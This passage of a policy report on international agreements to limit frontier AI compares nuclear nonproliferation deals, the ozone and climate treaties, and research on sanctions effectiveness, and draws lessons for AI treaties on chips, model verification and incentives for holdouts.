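Washington can't threaten to withdraw protection from countries it doesn't protect, so deals with adversaries have relied on other rewards and threats. Mehta, in *Delaying Doomsday*, finds that countries are most likely to abandon a weapons programme when others threaten sanctions and also offer rewards that let leaders save face at home, while military force remains possible. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Mehta combined a statistical analysis of all countries that had pursued the bomb with case studies of India, Iran and North Korea, based on interviews and archives.

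India and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, and Iran's intentions are in dispute, so the case studies can't show that a reversal lasts. Combining sanctions with rewards still makes sense, because sanctions give a leader a reason to stop and rewards give him something to show the generals and scientists who want to continue.

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but nobody finished the power reactors, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the NPT and tested a bomb. Some concluded that North Korea had always meant to cheat, others that the United States had been a laggard on its own promises. Both have a point. North Korea did pursue enrichment while the deal was in force, but abandoning the deal also left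 it free to use the plutonium that had been frozen.

Libya's reversal was more complete. The country had been under sanctions for years over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. Secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons began in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached. In October, Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up the nuclear weapons programme. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year.

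Gaddafi had been trying to settle with the West since the late 1990s, so sanctions explain the direction of his policy better than the invasion of Iraq does. Fear after the invasion and the intercepted ship may explain why he acted in 2003. He also had little to surrender, since much of the equipment was still in boxes and Libya was far from making a bomb.

### Iran, from the 2015 deal to the blockade

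Iran had signed the NPT but hidden some of its nuclear work from inspectors. In 2015 it accepted limits well beyond the treaty's requirements. It disposed of about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. It also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, a level suited to power stations and far below the roughly 90% that bombs generally need. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions.

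The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Those were real weaknesses, but Iran was keeping within the main limits and continued to do so for another year. It began to exceed them in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. The most natural explanation is that the United States had withdrawn its sanctions relief. Iran might have expanded its programme anyway when the limits expired, but that was years away. One reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF took the episode as a sign of how tempting it is to break commitments made by a president of the other party.

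On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. It also ended inspections at the bombed sites. According to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026), the agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium on the day the bombing began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors no longer know where it is.

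Pressure through the IAEA did not restore inspectors' access to Iran. When the agency's board passed a resolution in November 2025 urging Iran to cooperate, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

Talks followed in early 2026. According to officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Iran offered on 26 February to pause enrichment for several years and then run a limited programme under broad inspection. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, argued that using nonproliferation to justify such attacks damages the NPT's credibility.

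After a ceasefire in April, the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June that offered Iran more than the 2015 deal had. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the terms. Iran repeated its promise never to build a bomb and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions and quickly allowed Iran to sell oil. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate everything else, including enrichment.

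Fighting resumed within two weeks, and the 60 days ended in August without a deal. By then there were no talks and Washington was adding sanctions, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, had predicted trouble when the text came out. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), he argued that 25 years of diplomacy with Iran show that vague agreements fail and precise ones can succeed, even if they permit more than one would like. But Iran had been attacked in two successive years, the second time during negotiations, and might have distrusted a precise text as well.

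In mid-November the IAEA told its members that it did not know where at Isfahan another enrichment plant was, or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, Reuters, 2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that talks could resume on the basis of the June memorandum if Washington was serious, while a naval commander vowed to break the American blockade (*Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, Xinhua, 2026).

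Force did set Iran's nuclear programme back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But the 2015 deal had also reduced the programme, and inspectors knew where the uranium was while operating under it.

Iran has not left the NPT, though some of its politicians want to. In September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill to withdraw. According to the Egyptian news site Veto, another member of parliament said that Iran would stay, on instructions from above. He thought that a country should leave only once it has a bomb, and that even debating withdrawal could be harmful. A government that followed this advice would remain a member until it had a bomb, so its membership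 would be weak evidence of its plans.

### What other governments may have learned

India is the main example that could lead a government to conclude that holding out is worthwhile. It stayed outside the NPT and tested nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group still exempted it from the rule against nuclear exports to states without full inspections. The exemption gave India access to much of the civil nuclear trade that the treaty reserves for members that forgo nuclear weapons.

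Defenders of the waiver reply that few countries would want to follow India's example, because it went without most of that trade for 34 years. India also had to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, which brought some oversight to a country that was never going to disarm. But imported fuel for the civil reactors left more of India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it, so other holdouts could reasonably conclude that the waiver depended on being a large country that Washington wanted as a partner.

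Suppliers can also weaken their conditions for NPT members. In July 2026 Trump approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, an NPT member. Experts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026) warned that the agreement could provide the technologies needed to build a bomb.

The experiences of Libya and Ukraine seem to show that disarming is dangerous. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea's government publicly cited Libya as a warning. Russia, which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) concluded from the cases of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they took steps to limit their programmes.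 Threatening a state with punishment gives it no reason to stop if it expects to be punished anyway.

Neither Ukraine nor Libya had a working deterrent when it disarmed. Ukraine couldn't launch its missiles, and Libya had crates of parts. But Ukraine might have gained control of some warheads in the 20 years before Russia seized Crimea. Nobody can say how that would have ended, since Ukraine would have had to survive as an outcast in the meantime and Russia might have attacked sooner. South Africa and Kazakhstan disarmed without suffering for it, but they get much less attention than Ukraine and Libya.

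No new country has tested a bomb since North Korea in 2006, which suggests that these lessons have not yet caused a rush to build bombs. But Miller's data end in 2000, before Libya's disarmament, India's waiver and the American exit from the Iran deal. His evidence that threats deter comes from a period when countries could more easily believe that they would be left alone if they complied. Anderson and colleagues argue that American nonproliferation policy is already becoming less effective.

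A government that distrusts the other side will be more willing to give up something it can rebuild than something it can't. Suppose a weapons programme is worth 6 to a government, and foreign powers offer rewards worth 10 if it stops. If a broken promise would leave the government with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks they are at least 60% likely to keep their word. If it could restart the programme after a betrayal and recover 4 of the 6, it should accept if it thinks that likelihood is above a third.

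### Uranium, chips and models

Several AI treaty drafts borrow from the NPT, but the materials they would control differ from uranium in awkward ways.

| | Weapons material | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a state gets it | An enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium | A few advanced factories, mostly abroad | Training one, or copying someone else's |
| Whether inspectors can count it | Yes, by weight, if they have access | Mostly, though small sites are easier to hide | No, because copies are perfect and fit on a few disks |
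| How much is dangerous | An amount fixed by physics | An amount that falls as methods improve | One copy, plus chips to run it |
| Civil use | Reactor fuel, usually far below weapons grade | Almost everything people do with AI | Often the same model that could do harm |

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But an AI limit would go out of date, whereas the IAEA has for decades used the same figures for the material needed for one bomb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose a treaty bans training runs that need more than 100,000 chips, and better methods cut the number needed for the same result by two-thirds each year. After two years, anyone with about 11,000 chips could do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

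Giving up an AI model is harder to verify than giving up nuclear weapons. When South Africa disarmed, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with the records of the plant that had made it. If a developer deletes a dangerous model, no inspection can prove that it kept no copy. An agreement is therefore much more likely to control the next model than to recover an existing one, especially one that the developer has published.

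Civil and military uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI, because inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%. The separation isn't perfect, since most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is complete by the time it is fit for a power station, which is why Iran's civil programme caused so much alarm. But a country can forgo enrichment and still buy electricity. If it forgoes the most capable AI, it may also forgo medicines, software and economic growth. A coalition would therefore have to pay it more for abstaining or share the benefits of the AI that the agreement allows.

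Miller's result applies best to countries that rely on American chips and have not yet tried to build a frontier model. A credible threat to cut off supplies might keep them from starting. The threat would probably have less effect on China, whose AI programme is well under way and which has prepared for years to do without American technology. The deals with adversaries are closer precedents for China, and they worked while both sides kept their commitments.

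A pause in AI development is easier to reverse than nuclear disarmament, because a company that pauses keeps its staff, chips and models. It can restart if the others break the agreement, so by the arithmetic above it needs less trust to agree. But it can also leave more easily, as Iran did after the United States left the 2015 deal.

The hardest difference between the NPT and an AI slowdown is that a slowdown has to restrain the leading country itself. The NPT let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons and gave them an interest in stopping everyone else. The United States could pressure South Korea by threatening to withdraw its protection, but no country has that leverage over the United States.

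## Why did the ozone treaty gain every country while the climate treaties lost some?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restrained the leading countries first. It limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Every UN member has joined. Together they have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The climate treaties also called on rich countries to act first, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has left the Paris Agreement twice.

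### How the holdouts came in

When the treaty's 60 members met in London in June 1990, they accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the chemicals. About 100 UN members had not yet joined. China and India alone had more than a third of the world's people, and they would want far more CFCs once most of their homes had a refrigerator. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the head of the UN Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, warns that the treaty would mean little without incentives for such countries.

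Countries outside the ozone treaty already faced a trade ban, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members on 1 January 1990 and stop exporting to them on 1 January 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, and they could not subsidise sales of CFC-making equipment to non-members. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

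Such a ban costs outsiders more as membership grows. Suppose a country earns $1 million a year from selling refrigerators to each of ten foreign markets, and joining would cost it $4 million a year. If three of the ten belong to the treaty, the ban costs it $3 million, so it stays out. If six belong, it loses $6 million, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders lose another market. Members also lost little by carrying out the threat, since a ban on foreign CFCs protected their own chemical companies from competition. In Barrett's game, by contrast, members could punish an outsider only by harming themselves.

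Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Some thought this unfair, and one delegate in London complained that the rules held them to a level 70% below that of developed countries and that quotas were already turning investors away.

The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, starting with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* allowed for up to $80 million more as other countries joined. India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend it to their governments.

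China joined in June 1991 and the members raised the fund to $200 million. India joined in 1992, and by that December the fund stood at $240 million, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 03 December 1992 vol 215 c302W* (1992). In the first year after London, 17 countries joined, 13 of them developing, but donors had paid only $12.7 million into the fund by then, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991).

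The trade ban was apparently not enough by itself. It had been in the treaty since 1987, but China and India held out until the fund existed. The money can't have been the whole attraction either, because $80 million was only about four cents for each person in the two countries. The fund also made joining look fair, at a time when the ban was already making it less appealing to stay out.

Both governments could also expect more money later. The fund had paid out about $900 million by the time the developing countries' grace period ended in 1999 (edie, *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*). In 2013 it agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, by 2030 (ACHR News, *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*, 2013). China had to close both its working factories and its idle ones, which it could otherwise have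 restarted.

The donors have recently become less generous. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate.

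### Was it just an easy problem?

A rival explanation is that CFCs had cheap substitutes and few producers, so almost any treaty would have worked. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if no other country took part. With benefits so far above the costs, the United States would have cut its CFC use even if no other country had.

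Cutting fossil fuels was a much harder choice, because it affected most of the economy and much of the benefit went to other countries.

Cheap substitutes and high benefits explain very well why the rich countries signed, but they explain less about the holdouts. Ozone loss was worst towards the poles, so tropical countries had less to gain. South Korea, which had still not joined the treaty in 1991, had invested heavily in making CFCs and warned that sharp cuts could cause unemployment and unrest. It passed laws to restrict CFCs anyway and asked for technology and money in return.

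The treaty also helped make substitutes cheap, because companies that knew their old products would soon be illegal had good reason to invest in new ones. David Trippier, the outgoing president of the 1991 meeting, said that limiting the supply of CFCs had worked beyond expectations because it had pushed companies to find other ways of cleaning parts, blowing foam and preserving food.

In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to use the same arrangements to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Months after announcing that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump's first administration was still contributing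 to the Multilateral Fund, and one of its officials praised the Kigali deal as pragmatic, climatechange.ie reported.

The same government could therefore reject one climate agreement and support another. But HFCs don't settle the argument, because they also have substitutes, and American companies were selling those substitutes. Economics probably explains the leaders' support, while the trade ban and the fund explain why many of the other members joined.

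### Late Russians and illegal foam

Russia, Ukraine and Belarus inherited Soviet chemical plants and collapsing economies. In 1995 they told the other members that they would miss the start-of-1996 deadline for developed countries to stop making CFCs. They were unable rather than unwilling to comply, and as developed countries they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The other members arranged money for them through the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, on condition that the three countries reported their data and made progress. They also told Russia to export CFCs only to other former Soviet states. Russia objected, but its factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

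Smugglers had been selling new CFCs as recycled ones. In 1997 the members added a rule for any country that can't stop production on time despite taking every practicable step. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A* requires such a country to ban exports of used and recycled supplies of the chemical, except for destruction. The country can therefore still get help closing its factories, but it can't profit from the delay by selling abroad.

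Cheating was harder to deal with because nobody admitted it. All members had to stop making CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that its concentration in the air was falling too slowly, and that emissions must have been rising since about 2013.

The University of Bristol's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from nearby industrial regions. Researchers used weather data to work out where the air had come from, and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, more than doubling its emissions. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* traces most of this increase to the area around Shandong and Hebei provinces.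 Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has identified where the rest came from.

China stepped up inspections in late 2018 and 2019. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions then fell by 26% in one year, from about 70,000 tonnes to 52,000, roughly the level before the cheating began. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop, although the Chinese inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production.

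The exposure may have contributed less to the decline than the dates suggest. Emissions of related chemicals imply that production in eastern China was already falling in 2017–2018, so the decline may have begun before the scientists published. The exposure also came after much of the CFC-11 had gone into foams. Montzka and colleagues estimate that foams made while production continued hold an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, which will leak out slowly.

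Still, China faced no trade sanctions, and its emissions fell back to their old level within about a year of the discovery. The emissions apparently came from factories breaking Chinese law, which helped because the government could close them without giving up a policy of its own. A government that was cheating deliberately would have had less reason to cooperate.

The monitoring has gaps. Reported emissions of HFC-23, another powerful greenhouse gas, still don't match the amounts measured in the air. In November 2026 the members discussed new measuring stations, mainly for the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

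### Leaving, never joining and missing a target

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for developed countries only. Bill Clinton signed it for the United States in 1998, but the Senate was hostile and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American opponents objected most to its lack of limits for China and India, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains. The ozone treaty also gave both countries more lenient terms, but only for ten years.

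Canada joined Kyoto and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, so a country that overshot by 100 million tonnes would have to cut an additional 130 million later. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said that staying in would have meant spending about C$14 billion on emission credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could rule on Canada's compliance. A country can easily escape a penalty that falls in the next period if it can decline to take part in that period.

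The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets after two decades of failed attempts to negotiate them. Each country now writes its own target and the others examine it, a system that *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) calls pledge and review. Countries are not legally bound to meet their targets, but they must submit a new plan every five years. Most missed the February 2025 deadline for the latest plan, and these laggards faced no penalty. Only 57 of 194 parties had filed by that September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The number had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

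Only the United States has left the Paris Agreement. It first gave notice in November 2019, left a year later, and rejoined under Joe Biden in early 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records. A month later he notified the UN that the country would also leave the 1992 convention that underlies both climate treaties. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates that exit to 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention.

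Iran, Libya and Yemen, by contrast, never became parties to the Paris Agreement, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Counting them together with the United States would hide the fact that an exit takes away effort and money the other members had been relying on. The United States had usually paid about 22% of the convention secretariat's core budget, and Trump cancelled $4 billion promised to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries.

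The United States could return. It sent no delegation to COP31, the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. But *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors at the summit promised to rejoin "with humility". Their party had just won the congressional elections. Other governments will remember, though, that the last time the United States returned, it stayed for five years.

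### Did the American exit weaken anyone else's promises?

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and some promised more while it was leaving. China announced in September 2020 that it would become carbon neutral by 2060, and the European Union raised its 2030 target that December. Asia Times reports that in July 2025, after Trump's second notice of withdrawal, the two jointly pledged to strengthen and meet their targets.

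Those announcements don't show what countries would have pledged if the United States had stayed. Most countries submitted their 2025 plans late, but most had also missed the previous deadline, in February 2020. The United States was leaving then too, so comparing the two rounds doesn't show whether its exit caused the delays. The UN's review of national plans had found in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, that their overall ambition was stagnating.

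Specialists interviewed by Carbon Brief mostly expected little practical change from the American departure. Joanna Depledge, a researcher at Cambridge, said that an exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat but that the move to cleaner energy was now well advanced. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought talks might go better without Trump's negotiators, though a long absence could give reluctant countries an excuse to do nothing.

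COP31 then ended without an overall agreement. *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (Inter Press Service, 2026) attributes this to deep divisions, especially over fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. Its publisher, the Third World Network, generally sides with developing countries, which also disliked the EU's carbon tariffs. The quarrel was between members, though an American delegation might have helped to settle it, since the United States had often acted as a broker. Under Trump, however, it would more likely have joined those who opposed the text.

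The evidence is clearer that the United States weakened other countries' efforts by threatening them. In 2025 it warned governments and negotiators that they could face tariffs and lose visas if they supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the International Maritime Organization delayed the plan. An outsider with enough economic power can therefore harm an agreement more by threatening other countries than through its own emissions.

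The climate treaties also show that a leader, not just a follower, may openly abandon an agreement, and that one election can be enough to make it do so. The United States, the world's largest economy, refused to ratify Kyoto and left Paris twice, while much poorer countries stayed in. One of its objections to Kyoto was that the countries behind it could keep growing without limits, and American politicians now make the same objection to slowing down AI. But no country wins by emitting the most, so these cases don't show whether a leader or a follower would be likelier to attempt a secret breakout in AI.

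### Which parts would work for AI?

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for developing countries | The same, about ten years later | None | Each country sets its own |
| Trade with outsiders in what the treaty controls | Members ban it | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Money for developing countries | Covers the agreed extra cost of complying | Pays for individual projects | General climate funding |
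| If a member misses its target | Aid with conditions, and limits on exports | Deeper cuts in the next period | No penalty |

AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but like fossil fuels it has no cheap substitute. A treaty that banned only dangerous kinds of system and let companies sell safer ones might create some demand for substitutes. But CFC makers knew roughly what a safe refrigerant had to do, while AI developers can't yet reliably tell which very capable systems are safe.

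The ozone fund would be the simplest part of the treaty to copy. Its donors promised in advance to pay more as more countries joined, so a holdout could see that money would be available if it joined, and the donors did not have to pay for countries that stayed out. Rich countries may resist copying the fund. At the London meeting, one major donor insisted that it was not a precedent for other negotiations.

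A trade ban could apply to AI chips, which are even harder to make than CFCs. The exemption for countries that obey the limits without joining may be worth copying too. China has objected to closed groupings in AI, and a government that won't sign an American-led agreement might still accept inspections in return for trade. But a chip trade ban wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model that is already public.

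The grace period is more dangerous to copy. Late cuts by small users of CFCs added little to the total damage, but a state with ten extra years to develop AI might build something catastrophic. The cap of 0.3 kilograms per person is a better guide. It let developing countries use more CFCs as they grew, but only up to a fixed level. An AI agreement could likewise let followers advance to a level that everyone considers safe and require them to stop there.

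AI negotiators should also look at how the ozone treaty changes its limits. Members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed members and a majority of developing ones. The result binds every member without a new round of ratification. The original text only required members to halve their use of CFCs, and in London they replaced this with a complete end to CFCs by 2000. Adding new chemicals does require ratification, but a member that refuses is treated as an outsider in trade in those chemicals. AI limits will go out of date much faster than limits on chemicals, so a treaty that needed every parliament to approve each change would probably fall behind.

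Scientists caught the CFC-11 factories because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in other countries. An AI agreement can't use this method, since a secret training run emits nothing that identifies it. Even for CFC-11, about five years passed between the first extra emissions and the public report. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but five years is several times as long as the gap between the leading AI developers and their followers.

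## How often do sanctions work, and how large must a penalty be to make joining pay?

Members of the ozone treaty punished outsiders by refusing to trade with them, and all the outsiders eventually joined. Other economic penalties have a much more mixed record. *Economic sanctions* are limits on trade, finance, aid or travel that one or more countries (the *senders*) place on another (the *target*) to make it change its policy. Governments had about 600 sanctions programmes in place in 2023, three times as many as a decade earlier (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, *Economic Sanctions*, 2024). Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to more than half.

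### A third of the time, or almost never?

The most often quoted estimate is that sanctions work about a third of the time. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or goals, so they judged 204 outcomes and counted 70 (34%) as successes.

They scored each case out of 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again out of 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. A case that scores 3 on both therefore counts as a success, even though the sender got only part of what it wanted and the sanctions made only a modest contribution. A case in which the sender got everything it wanted, but mostly by other means, scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

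In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 1990 edition of the same study and accepted five of the 40 successes it claimed among 115 cases.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| The direct or indirect use of force settled the matter | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
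| Success | 5 |

By this count the success rate is about 4%. The two counts differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve political goals by themselves, so he did not count a sanction that helped an army to win as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions credit for helping. David Baldwin, a political scientist, considered whether the two sides were simply "talking about different things".

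Pape's question is closer to the one an AI coalition would ask, since the coalition would presumably hope to avoid a war. But he also left out trade disputes, because he considered them weak evidence about more ambitious political goals. A demand that a country let inspectors into its data centres has something in common with both trade disputes and political ones, so his 4% success rate is probably too low for AI.

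### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Neither count includes many threats, so both may have the problem Miller described for nuclear weapons, where the countries easiest to deter never face sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, extends the argument to sanctions in general. If each side knew exactly what the other would do, nobody would impose sanctions, because senders would make only the threats that were going to work. In practice, some targets think the sender is bluffing and others are willing to endure the sanctions.

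Threats are hard to study because governments often make them in private. Drezner avoided this problem by studying American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where the law sets out an official procedure for making threats. He counted a threat as a success only if the other government made the change and put it into practice.

| Subject of the dispute | Successes when the United States only threatened | Successes when it imposed sanctions |
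|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The United States' success rate with sanctions is 42% if only imposed sanctions are counted, and 59% if threats are included.

These were fairly narrow demands from the country with the world's largest market, so the rates would be lower for a demand to give up a weapon or a lead in technology. Drezner admits that governments may never threaten the countries they expect to refuse, which would also bias the results in the other direction, making threats look more effective than they are.

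A much larger collection covers the whole world and every kind of dispute. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, list 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Their success rate depends heavily on two choices:

| What counts as success | Cases with a known outcome | All cases, with unknown outcomes as failures |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, wholly or partly | 37.5% | 27.2% |
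| The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 56% | 40.8% |

The same data can therefore support claims that sanctions fail almost three times in four or that they usually work. The 56% figure is more generous because it counts settlements as successes, even though the sender normally gives something up as well. Nearly half of the cases are also pure trade disputes, which Pape would have excluded.

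Threats also do better than imposed sanctions here, but by a smaller margin. Under the broader definition of success, with unknown outcomes counted as failures, 46% of the cases that ended with a threat succeeded, compared with 37% of those in which the sender imposed sanctions. Selection has an effect, but sanctions are still a weak instrument after accounting for it.

A coalition should judge a failed sanction partly by its effect on later threats. A threat is believable only if the sender sometimes carries it out, and it mostly has to do so against targets that won't give in. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that these failed sanctions are worth having because they keep later threats credible. No dataset can fully test this, since it would have to include governments that never misbehaved because they expected sanctions if they did.

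### What raises the odds

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51% of outcomes when the demand was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner. The rate was about 30% for sanctions that sought a major policy change or a change of government, and 21% for those meant to stop small military adventures.

Sanctions work more often against friends than enemies. The success rate was 46% when the two countries had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral and 19% when they were hostile. Even the 19% overstates what sanctions achieve alone, because seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. Friends usually trade more with each other, so they have more to lose. An enemy that expects further demands also has to consider that conceding now may leave it less able to resist them. This would be a serious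 obstacle in AI, where a rival would be giving up a capability it might want in the next dispute.

Democracies gave in 47% of the time and autocracies 28%, but the evidence that the type of government matters is weaker after controlling for other differences between the cases.

Hufbauer and colleagues also found that successful sanctions cost the target more, an average of 3.3% of national income compared with 1.6% in failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* reports that sanctions on trade worth 1% of a country's GDP lower its GDP by only 0.3 percentage points on average over five years. At that rate, a loss of 3.3% would require sanctions on trade worth 11% of GDP. This estimate is very rough because the two studies measure losses differently, but the institute also found that serious damage begins when the sanctioned trade is worth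 about 10% of GDP.

Researchers have proposed many other influences on success, but their results often conflict. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 of them in every possible combination, using 262,143 statistical models. Only heavy costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably raised the odds of success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

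Sanctions by several countries also succeed more often than sanctions by one. In Morgan and colleagues' data, the target gave in 51% of the time when countries acted together and 31% of the time when one acted alone. Part of that gap may arise because reasonable demands, which targets are more likely to accept, also attract coalitions more easily. Still, a group of countries can do more damage and leaves the target fewer others to trade with.

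Delay hurts the sender because targets adapt. Iran's output of some farm products, for example, rose by as much as 30% under trade sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore advise senders to apply full pressure from the start instead of raising it step by step.

Some of these conditions are becoming harder to meet. Peez's *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* describes a steep decline in US-European cooperation and a slow retreat from the dollar by countries that expect sanctions. He also thinks the second Trump administration often demands too much. Sanctions are most useful when the demand is narrow and the target knows exactly what it must do to end them.

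### Leaks through third countries

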